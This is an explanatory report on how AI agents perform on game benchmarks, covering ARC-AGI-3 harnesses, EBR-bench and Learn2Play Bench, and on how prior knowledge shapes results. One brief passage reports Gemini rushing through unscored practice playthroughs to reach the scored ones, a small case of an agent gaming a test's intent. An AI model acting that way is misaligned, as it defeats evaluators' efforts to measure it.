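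The textual version still had much more help than Sol had in OpenAI's test, where Sol could not run code. Being able to run code and use files probably explains much of the rise from 38.3% to finishing every level, but the two tests also differ in their prompts and in how they handle a stuck agent. Each configuration in the main study played each game only once, so some of the small differences between versions may be due to chance.

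Other developers have found simpler ways to supply the same help. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research on PRO-LONG, which keeps the full history in a log outside the conversation and lets the model search it with code. PRO-LONG matched the scores of Schema and a similar harness with a quarter to a sixth of the tokens. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors used an approach of this kind to win first place for best paper in ARC Prize's 2026 competition.

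Tools don't help a model that can't use them well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a May test of the agent software OpenClaw, which ARC Prize adapted to the games. With memory and code execution, it scored only 5.2% on the public set.

### Systems that ran without the internet

Entries in ARC Prize's Kaggle competition run offline on a single graphics processor, so entrants can use only models they can download.

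ARC Prize (2026) describes the three leading entries at the end of June. Tufa Labs came first with the Duck, which ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model. The Duck turns each screen into Python variables, and the model plays by writing code in a live session. The Duck deletes its oldest messages, much like the official harness that OpenAI criticized, but code can keep information in the session after the messages are gone. Tufa Labs found that the model played worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised.

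The runners-up, Reki and forge, both gave Google's Gemma 4 31B images of the screen and asked it for the next move. Forge can also generate several candidate moves and have a judge choose between them, but its best run had this turned off. Its developer warned that scores on the public games were a poor predictor of scores on the hidden ones.

By the end of the competition, the best offline entries scored much higher than the best company models had in July. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

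*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which reached 75.56% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. This leaderboard shows scores during the contest and is unrelated to ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Storing them at the usual 16 bits each takes about 350 gigabytes, too much for one processor. Frieder removed parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number, then trained the compressed model to behave like the original.

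Frieder's agents test their ideas about a game by making short batches of moves. They record confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files, which remain available when the conversation gets too long. The system doesn't adjust the model's parameters during a game, but in one submission Frieder switched after six hours to a version of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the result to the combined effect of many small choices.

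These entries are the best evidence that high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't require prior exposure to the private games. ARC Prize never sends those games to a company's servers, so the entries' models could not have learned them that way.

### Which explanation fits the evidence

Exposure to the public games could have raised scores on them. All 25 have been online since March, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so Rodionov says the results show only that agents have saturated the public set. Written knowledge of a game can help a lot. In *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written after playing them. A model that had read similar guides in training might also have done well.

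Exposure to the public games probably didn't cause most of the increase. Sol scored only 13.3% on those games with the official harness, so whatever it remembered about them was little use on its own. Its training data was the same in every row of the table above, so the increase to about 99% must come from the harness, even if a better harness made it easier to use some half-remembered facts. Exposure to the public games also can't explain much of the increase on the semi-private games, which mostly have different mechanics.

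Better memory clearly matters. On the same hidden games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, which adds only memory, so a score near 100% on those games doesn't require code execution. The other models in the first table scored 16 to 48 points higher with the adapter.

The share of the rise that came from better models depends on which change is counted first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, a difference of about 92 points. Changing the model first, on the standard harness, accounts for 55 of those points and leaves 37 for the adapter. Nobody has published a semi-private score for Sol with better memory, but if its score had tripled as it did on the public games, it would have been about 22%. On that assumption, better memory accounts for about 15 points and the better model for 77. Both calculations attribute more than half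 of the rise to the model, provided that the standard harness didn't change much between July and September.

The scoring formula made the rise steeper because it heavily penalizes extra actions. ARC Prize found that a model that understands a game usually plays it about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. A modest improvement in how often a model works out the rules can therefore produce a very large increase in its score.

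The evidence doesn't show how much of the rise came from better general ability and how much from training on similar games. Either would improve the model without changing the harness, and either would carry over to hidden games in the same format. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, an agent whose weights retained what it learned from one game to the next scored 63.1% on the public set in May. This suggests that practice can help, but the agent used its own harness, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of practice.

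Scores on ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of static puzzles, suggest that general puzzle-solving skill isn't enough:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |

ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small within about two points of each other on the static puzzles and 70 points apart on the games. Sonnet may have done better on the games because it had a better memory set-up, more training on long tasks of any kind, or practice on grid games. The first explanation would be easy to check by running both models on the standard harness. Telling the other two apart would require information about the training data, which the developers haven't published.

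## Do agents improve at an unfamiliar game by playing it repeatedly?

ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether strong models learn new games better or have had more practice on similar ones. Some researchers test learning more directly by having an agent play the same unfamiliar game many times and checking whether its score rises. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the agent can retain what it learns only in its conversation history or notes.

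### What a rising score can show

A model's first score depends on its prior knowledge, reasoning ability and luck. Prior knowledge is available from the first attempt, so it can't by itself explain later improvement. A model whose score rises from 20 to 70 over repeated attempts has probably learned something from playing, while one that scores 70 throughout has shown no sign of learning, even though it may be the stronger player.

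Score gains can also mislead. A model that starts at 90 out of 100 can gain at most 10 points, so a weaker model may appear to learn more. Luck can look like progress if researchers compare a first score with the best of many attempts. For example, a single roll of a die averages 3.5, while the best of ten rolls averages about 5.8, even though practice doesn't improve the rolls. Comparing equal numbers of early and late attempts avoids this problem.

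An agent that finds a very strong move by luck and writes it down will score higher from then on, and its score chart will look much like that of an agent that got better at the whole game. If the game is identical every time, the agent may only be repeating moves that worked, like the GVGAI programs that won on their training levels and failed on slightly different ones. Playing may also lead a model to recall something from its training data.

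### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and pursues objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test that uses the first five in-game days of a campaign. An experienced player needs two to four hours for this segment and can score up to 21 objectives.

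The research group chose the game because it is fairly obscure, so models are unlikely to know good strategies from training. It consists almost entirely of cards, which a harness can describe in text, so weak vision can't explain a poor result. It also rewards long-term strategy, such as building a good deck, and careful play on each turn.

Agents played the segment 10 or 30 times, with the rulebook, a card database and a map. Only the last 20% of playthroughs counted toward the score, and the prompt encouraged the agents to use the earlier ones to learn and take notes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Gemini rushed through practice playthroughs 21 to 24 to reach the scored ones sooner.

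The agents' main tactical weakness was managing fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who takes less fatigue has more time to pursue objectives.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

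These figures fit a deck of 24 cards that loses one card per round to normal play and the rest to fatigue. For the two models, 24 / (1 + 2.1) gives about 7.7 rounds. The expert therefore gets almost twice as many rounds as the models, apart from any difference in how well they use each round. An expert usually deals with threats efficiently before going after an objective, whereas the agents often went straight for the objective and took the fatigue.

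They also experimented little with their decks. The main choices (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles) allow 32 broad types of deck, and the strongest deck may be able to score twice as much as the weakest. Yet the models used their most common type in 50% to 100% of their practice playthroughs. Newer models didn't experiment more, and Claude Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Claude Opus 4.1.

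To test whether the agents struggled to find good strategies or to use them, the researchers gave the agents a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The agents gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the agents had trouble turning general advice into good decisions.

Epoch AI interpreted the flat scores as evidence that models remain fairly limited by what their training covered. That was a reasonable reading, but the evidence was thin because each model had only one to three independent runs and the human comparison relied on one expert's recollection of a recent game. The researchers also acknowledged that a better harness might bring out more learning, although quick trials with code execution and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

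### An overpowered card

GPT-6 Astra later reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports. Epoch AI has since banned the card and removed it from the reference material.

The benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, explains that the card lets a player bypass much of the game, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. The researchers wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model can find "one weird trick". Earlier models had used the card without realizing its full potential. Several of them scored about the same without it, so the ban probably didn't make their older scores misleading.

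There is a case against the ban, since looking for the strongest card is a large part of practice in a deck-building game, and the best human player in the group's own study used the same card. Astra's perfect scores were also legitimate under the rules, but they don't show whether it discovered the card's strength through play or worked it out from the card database before its first turn. Only discovery through play would be learning from experience. The ban also left more room to measure improvement, since a model was already completing the test perfectly more than half the time.

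### Human players and newer models

In July and August 2026, Epoch AI recruited 15 people, with varying experience of the game, from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators. Two dropped out early. The other 13 played a text version up to ten times, and their final two playthroughs counted. They earned $30 an hour plus a bonus for high scores. The best of them completed all 21 objectives.

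The benchmark's main score is now the better of an agent's last two playthroughs. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the leading models have on average scored higher than the median human, and they occasionally match the best human. The comparison may understate the models' ability, because current models have to play without the banned card, while the humans played before the ban and at least the best of them benefited from the card.

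An agent can score high by playing well from the start, without improving, so the researchers also calculate a learning score for each model. They give the agent a long run of ten playthroughs and a separate short run of two, in which they tell it to score as high as possible immediately. They then compare the better of the last two playthroughs in the long run with the better of the two in the short run, so that the long run doesn't get more chances at a lucky score.

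In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two to three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The July result therefore no longer holds for the best models.

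The comparison with people is less exact because each person can play the game for the first time only once. For people, Epoch AI subtracts the better of their first two playthroughs from the better of their last two. The participants knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count, so they might have tried less hard at first, which would make their improvement look larger. The researchers reviewed the records and saw no sign of this.

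Scores also depend on when agents compact their history, which they do regularly in this test. In August, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when it compacted after 250,000 tokens than when it compacted near its token limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal roughly 2.5 to 3 objectives, about as much as most leading models gained from practice.

An outside auditor, Generality Labs, praised the game's construction but argued that EBR-bench's approach to memory understates what agents can learn. It found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them, as they also did in Slay the Spire 2. The auditor suggested forcing agents to reorganize their notes regularly, but the researchers declined because they consider keeping good notes part of the skill they want to measure. EBR-bench therefore measures how well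 agents learn with little outside help, and the same model might learn much more with a better memory system.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

Agents can read the rulebook for Earthborne Rangers, but *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 20 text games whose rules the player has to discover. Some rules deliberately contradict common sense. In one game about office life, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion but working hard doesn't. In another, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes from which ones he accepts and rejects.

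On each turn the agent receives a description and a list of valid actions, then picks one. Agents play 15 of the games five times in a row and the five hardest games ten times. The researchers repeat each series three times, and the agent starts each one with no memory of the others.

Scores in different games use different scales, so the team converts each one to a percentage of a reference score, which is the best possible score where the researchers could establish it. It then calculates the learning gain:

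learning gain = (average of the last k scores) − (average of the first k scores)

Here k is half the number of attempts, rounded down, with a maximum of 3, so it is 3 for a game of ten attempts and 2 for a game of five. Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 60, 50 and 70 in five attempts. The first two scores average 25 and the last two average 60, so the learning gain is +35, with the middle score left out.

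The team also fits a straight line through all the scores and reports its slope, which is 12 points per attempt in this example. To describe how well the agent plays, the team reports its average score and its peak, which is the average of the best scores from the three series. The overall results give each of the five hardest games three times the weight of each other game.

The models in this table all used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that can write files and run programs.

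| Player | Peak | Average | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Top five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
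| All human players | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

Every model improved with practice. The researchers also ran three models in a simple harness that erased all memory between attempts, and their learning gains were +0.3, −0.1 and −5.1. The gains in the table are far larger, so most of them must come from experience. Claude Opus 5's −5.1 roughly indicates how much a gain can vary for reasons other than learning, and Qwen's lead of about two points over Opus 5.5 is well within that range.

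Qwen's larger gain may also reflect its lower starting point. If scores rise steadily, Opus 5.5 started at about 50 and Qwen at about 39. Opus 5.5 would then have gained a larger share of the points still available to it, about 46% compared with about 41% for Qwen.

### Comparing agents with people

Li and colleagues emphasize that the best human players reached higher peaks than any agent, but the comparison favors the humans. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the best players' peak of 84.3 comes from picking the best player separately for each game, so no one person achieved it across the whole set. The agents' figures average three runs without picking the best. The average human's peak of 43.6 is lower than that of ten of the eleven models tested in OpenCode.

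The agents also had an advantage because the students could not use code or AI tools. In a game about predicting a hidden machine's behaviour, Opus 5 wrote programs to find rules that fit its observations and scored 100 twice. The two best human players had stopped testing the machine by the last attempt.

A better harness brings the agents closer to the best humans. Claude Opus 5 peaked at 81.8 in Claude Code, compared with 74.5 in OpenCode, and its learning gain rose from +21.3 to +27.1. GPT-5.6 Sol's peak rose from 57.0 to 74.3 in OpenAI's Codex. As with ARC-AGI-3, models did better in their own developers' software. Nobody has published a result for Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, but an improvement like Opus 5's would put it above 84.3.

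The study also reports that people vary their approach more than agents. The sequences of actions in consecutive attempts were 54% similar for people and 66% similar for agents. After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. These figures are weak evidence of a general difference because they compare the top three people in each game with a pool of agents using Opus 5, some of which kept no memory of earlier attempts. An agent that has forgotten its last attempt will tend to repeat it. The recovery rate for people is also based on only 39 drops in score.

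### Raw histories and summaries

The team compared several ways of carrying experience from one attempt to the next. The simplest copies the complete record of earlier attempts into the prompt and drops the oldest ones only when it runs out of space. The others process the record first:

- Reflexion writes short lessons after each attempt.
- ReasoningBank extracts reusable pieces of reasoning.
- Agent Workflow Memory saves sequences of steps from successful attempts.
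- EvoTest rewrites the agent's instructions and a small program that tracks the state of the game.

The table gives each method's learning gain with three models. OpenCode, in the last row, also keeps earlier attempts in its ongoing session and lets the model decide when to review them.

| Method | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 |
| Complete record | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 |
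| Reflexion | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 |
| ReasoningBank | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 |
| EvoTest | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 |
| OpenCode | +17.1 | +21.3 | +9.2 |

Excluding OpenCode, the complete record gives the highest average gain, about 11 points, followed by Reflexion at 10. The complete record clearly leads only with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. With Opus 5, four methods are within three points of each other, and EvoTest reaches the highest peak. Complete records often beat summaries, but not consistently.

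Li and colleagues think summaries can turn a hasty conclusion into a rule. In GemForge, the player combines gems to make more valuable ones. One agent using EvoTest combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its instructions later prohibited combining gems of the middle or upper tiers, including combinations it had never tried. Its score rose on the second attempt and then hardly changed.

Opus 5, running in OpenCode, made much the same mistake without EvoTest's rewriting. After one failed combination, it concluded that it should never combine third-tier gems, treated its list of recipes as complete, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points. A complete record lets a model recheck its conclusions but doesn't ensure that it will.

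OpenCode produced the largest gains with all three models. Unlike the memory methods, which follow fixed steps, it lets the model check a plan or run a calculation before acting. GPT-5 Mini still had a lower peak in OpenCode (34.0) than in the harness with no memory (48.7).

### Knowing a rule and using it

In Haunted Inn, the player assigns guests to rooms and learns by trial and error which arrangements are dangerous. In one run, Opus 5 worked out that actors must not stay next to scholars and that guests carrying lanterns must avoid the room with the mirror. It then gave each guest the first room that seemed safe, which left no safe room for the last actor.

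The agent had learned the rules but hadn't considered how each choice limited later ones. It noticed this afterwards, wrote that it needed to keep some rooms in reserve, and changed its approach on the next attempt. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests were different, so the change of plan is better evidence of improvement. The agent had learned something about planning as well as the rules, but only after a failure made the problem obvious.

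### Applying what an agent has learned

In ten of the 20 games, the characters, objects or layouts change on every attempt while the underlying rules stay the same. The team also ran these games with the same version every time to measure how much harder the changes make learning. The table shows how many points the agents' scores rose per attempt over ten attempts.

| Agent | Same version each time | New version each time |
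|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game stayed the same, but it lost more than half of that improvement when the version changed. Much of what it learned was probably specific to one version, such as which menu item had worked. Opus 5 lost much less. In the office game, it had learned which details of a boss's desk predict what that boss likes, so it could apply the rule to a new boss. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch.

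A given rise in score is therefore weaker evidence of learning if the game stays the same than if it varies. Of the six, Sonnet 5 would look like the best learner in the first column but one of the worst in the second.

### Why the two studies differed

The results disagree partly because of which models were tested. Epoch AI mainly tested models from the first half of 2026, while most of the strongest results on Learn2Play Bench come from later models. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025, also improved on the new games.

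The games reward different kinds of learning. In Learn2Play Bench, the agents start without knowing the rules, so a single discovery can raise the score immediately and fit in one line of notes. In Earthborne Rangers, they can read the rules before playing, so practice has to improve their judgment about things like when to deal with a threat and when to ignore it, which is much harder to write down. The small benefit of the first strategy guide supports this explanation, since even good expert advice didn't make the agents play well.

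Feedback is also clearer in the text games. Their outcomes are deterministic, so an agent that changes one choice and gets a different result can usually tell why. An agent playing Earthborne Rangers makes a long series of decisions, and it is hard to tell from the final score which of them were mistakes. Agents also compact their history several times in each playthrough, so they may have lost the details by the end.

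The gap between the two sets of results has narrowed. The October gains on EBR-bench were two to five objectives out of 21, or 10 to 24 points on a 100-point scale. Most models gained 10 to 25 points on Learn2Play Bench, although the two tests calculate improvement differently. Running Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 on Learn2Play Bench would help show how much of the original disagreement came from the models and how much from the games.

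## How much does a new game share with games the model already knows?

An agent never starts a new game with nothing to go on. Even a game released last week has things in common with older ones, and a language model has read about thousands of those. A new game can share at least four things with them:

- its look: a picture of a key suggests a locked door, even to someone who has never played the game
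- its genre conventions: a countdown usually means danger, so a player who meets the sandworm in Slay the Spire 2 has good reason to keep its timer above zero
- its rules: "Isolation", one of the games that o1 wrote, has the same rules as node Kayles
- its winning strategies: a player of the original Slay the Spire knows to build a deck whose damage keeps growing, which also works in the sequel

A new game can share some parts of a known game without sharing others. If someone gave every chess piece a new name and shape, the game would look unfamiliar, but a player who recognized it as chess could use everything written about chess. The clearest evidence on how much each part matters comes from experiments that change one part and keep the others the same.

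### Hiding what things look like

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measures how much people rely on a game's look. The team built a small platform game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They redrew the game in several ways without moving anything, so the shortest route stayed the same. For each version, they paid 120 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to finish as quickly as possible. Nobody played twice, and the instructions did not explain the goal.

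| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Disguised empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
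| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues removed | 20 | 40 |

Replacing the game's pictures with plain blocks more than doubled the time people took to finish, apparently because they could no longer guess the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original, but only 42 of 120 people did with plain blocks. Misleading pictures slowed people down even more. The 20-minute average for the last version probably understates its difficulty, because many people gave up and the team had to more than double the pay to keep others playing.

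The ladder version kept the pictures but changed the rule for climbing, so that players had to press up and then alternate between left and right. This one change doubled the time they took, slowing them nearly as much as removing the pictures altogether.

Redrawing a game might also make the screen harder to read, regardless of what the player already knows. To check this, the team trained a reinforcement learning program, which starts with no knowledge of keys or ladders, on versions of a smaller game. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised empty space made no significant difference. But the program took about twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network relies on that resemblance. The check is useful but imperfect because the full game was too hard for the program and the averages include only training runs that succeeded.

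ARC-AGI-3 excludes recognizable pictures such as keys, so its games resemble the version with plain blocks. Players can still assume that the screen contains objects, and hiding the objects slowed people down much more than hiding what the objects were. A person or model starting an ARC-AGI-3 game therefore keeps some of the most useful prior knowledge.

### Hiding the names

For a language model that reads text, names do much of the work of pictures. Planning researchers have long used Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the right stacks. A formal description lists the facts that can be true and the moves that change them. Mystery Blocksworld gives the facts and moves meaningless names and keeps everything else the same. Here is an example with invented names:

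```
Blocksworld          Renamed
(clear a)            (vop a)
(on-table a)         (dreb a)
(pick-up a)          (yin a)
(stack a b)          (kulm a b)
```

Hiding common-sense knowledge from models is meant to test whether they use it when they plan and how much worse they do without it, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). A program that works from the logic of the rules, like the entries in the Stanford competition, would be unaffected.

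Replacing familiar names hurt older models a lot. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, and gradually replaced the names. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40% with all of them replaced. The shortest solution to each problem stayed the same, so the planning itself did not get harder. But some of the drop may come from trouble handling unfamiliar words, because the extra failures were all malformed or impossible moves, and one miscopied name was enough to fail a plan.

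In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested stronger models on much harder problems, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, then made a copy of each with the names replaced by random strings. The models could not use tools. Scorpion Maidu, in the last row, is a conventional planning program that won a track of a 2023 planning competition.

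| Problems solved out of 360 | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Renaming the problems reduced GPT-4.1's performance to zero, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini also wrote far more reasoning on the renamed problems, so they were still harder for it. Models have improved since, and the gap between original and renamed problems has probably narrowed further.

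A model can still recognize a renamed problem by its rules, which renaming doesn't change. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone. One was Sokoban, which it recognized as a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid. A model that recognizes Blocksworld can use a well-known strategy, such as putting every block on the table before stacking any.

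Recalling familiar puzzles can't be the main reason for Gemini's success on the renamed problems. If it were, Gemini should have lost more ground on the four kinds of problem it never identified. Instead, the number it solved fell by seven in both groups, from 104 among the kinds it recognized and from 141 among the kinds it didn't.

### Training on one game and testing on another

Other experiments add knowledge instead of removing it. *Orak* is a collection of 12 popular video games, with recordings of strong models playing them. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the recordings from ten of the games to fine-tune, or train further, two small Llama models with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. They then tested the models on the other two games, Super Mario and 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models only on Baba Is You,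 a puzzle game in which the player rearranges words to change the rules.

| Score out of 100 | Before | After training on ten other games | After training on Baba Is You only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario, 1B model | 18.7 | 26.7 | 23.5 |
| Super Mario, 3B model | 31.8 | 34.4 | 24.9 |
| 2048, 1B model | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 2048, 3B model | 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Park and colleagues say the models trained on ten games were significantly better at the two unseen games, but the evidence is weak. The gains in Super Mario are small compared with the differences between runs. In 2048, choosing moves at random scores 5.5, which is higher than every Llama result in the table. Before the extra training, the models kept repeating a move that did nothing, and the software ends the game after five such moves in a row. The models may have learned little more than to stop repeating that move.

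The same problem affects the comparison between genres. After training on Baba Is You alone, the models improved by an average of 1,600% in 2048, another puzzle game, and by 2% in Super Mario. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that training helps most within a genre. They may be right, but the 1,600% is so large mainly because the starting score was 0.1. The models also roughly doubled or quadrupled their very low scores in Ace Attorney, a courtroom game from a different genre.

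Practice carried over better within a single game. In Street Fighter III, the larger model's score rose from 12 to 40 even though the recordings showed one character, Ken, and the test used another, Chun-Li.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled experiment in *NitroGen*. They trained a model on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. The recordings show the player's button presses on screen, so the model could learn which action goes with which picture. For each of two games, they left the game out of training, fine-tuned the model on a limited amount of play from it, and compared the result with an otherwise identical model trained only on that game.

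The broad training raised the share of tasks completed by 10% on average. With only 30 hours of play from the new game, the gain reached 52% on one type of task. These are relative gains, so a 52% gain would raise a success rate of 25% to 38%. This is good evidence that experience of other games helps, because the two models differed only in whether they had the broad training. However, one of the two left-out games was an action role-playing game, a genre that made up 35% of the training hours, so the model had already seen a lot of similar play.

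### Unseen expansions and unseen genres

Lumine 2, released in December 2026, is an example of an agent carrying skills across commercial games. It watches the screen and plays in real time with a keyboard and mouse. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that developers trained the agent on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games. The agent finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large open-world role-playing game, in 23.7 hours, and then that of its expansion, Phantom Liberty, which was not in its training data. It also made hours of progress in other unseen games, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 14 of the 35 games in the evaluation were unseen.

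Phantom Liberty, the Cyberpunk 2077 expansion, is the weakest of these tests of generalization. It adds a new district, characters and missions, but keeps the original's controls, menus, map markers and nearly all its combat. An agent that can finish the original mostly has to handle new scenery and a new story. Lumine 2 is also built on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model released more than two years after the expansion, so the model may have learned about the missions from walkthroughs even though the agent had never seen them played.

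A different game can change what the actions do and what the player is trying to achieve, so the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that success on unseen levels does not establish that an agent can transfer its skills to another game. Even transfer to new levels can be difficult, as shown by the GVGAI programs that failed on new levels of familiar games. The table orders the kinds of unseen content roughly from most to least familiar.

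| What is new | Example | What the player can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | Another seed in Slay the Spire | Look, conventions, rules and strategies |
| A character or level | Chun-Li in Street Fighter III | Look, conventions, most rules and some strategies |
| An expansion | Phantom Liberty | Nearly all of the look, rules and strategies |
| A title in a familiar genre | Phantom Blade Zero | Conventions, and some rules and strategies |
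| A genre | Ace Attorney, after training only on Baba Is You | Reading, reasoning and very general habits |

The order is only a guide, because a new character can be less familiar to the model than a whole expansion, and genre labels are loose. In *Lumine* (2025), which describes the first version of the agent, the agent trained on Genshin Impact, an open-world role-playing game, and then completed a one-hour mission in a region of the game it had never visited. Without further training, it also completed the opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, and a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves. Wuthering Waves plays much like Genshin Impact. Honkai: Star Rail comes from the same studio as Genshin Impact and looks similar, but its battles are turn-based, so completing its opening chapter is the more impressive result.

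Some tests use environments less similar to the training games. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports results on browser games, the shooter Doom and 3D simulators, none of which its agent had trained on. The agent beat first-time human players in two of the browser games. However, the testers paused those games while the model chose its next action, so slow responses didn't hurt its results.

Lumine 2 was trained on 134 games, so few genres can be entirely new to it, and a more useful test would measure how much its play worsens as games get less familiar. The published results don't allow this because, as Faisal points out, they include no success rates or retry counts for individual games. Zou reports that controlling the character is no longer the main difficulty, and that recurring failures point to problems with memory and learning during play. We would expect this if movement and combat skills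 carry over between games but the details of each game have to be learned while playing it.

### Estimating prior knowledge from old and new content

When a model does better on old content than on new content, comparing it with human players can help show how much of the gap comes from difficulty and how much from prior knowledge. Slay the Spire 2, for example, has some characters from the original game and some new ones. People who have played neither game have no prior knowledge of the old characters, so any gap in their results should come from difficulty. The model's gap should come from both difficulty and prior knowledge.

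The win rates here are invented.

| Invented win rates | Old characters | New characters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 20% |
| People new to both games | 50% | 33% |

The calculation uses odds because differences in percentage points get squeezed near 0% and 100%.

1. The model's odds are 60/40 = 1.5 with the old characters and 20/80 = 0.25 with the new ones. Its odds are therefore 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 times as good with the old characters.
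2. People's odds are 50/50 = 1 with the old characters and 33/67, or about 0.5, with the new ones. Their odds are about twice as good with the old characters.
3. Dividing the model's ratio by the human one gives 6 / 2 = 3.

By this estimate, prior knowledge triples the model's odds with the old characters. Without it, the model's odds would be 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, a win rate of about 33% instead of 60%.

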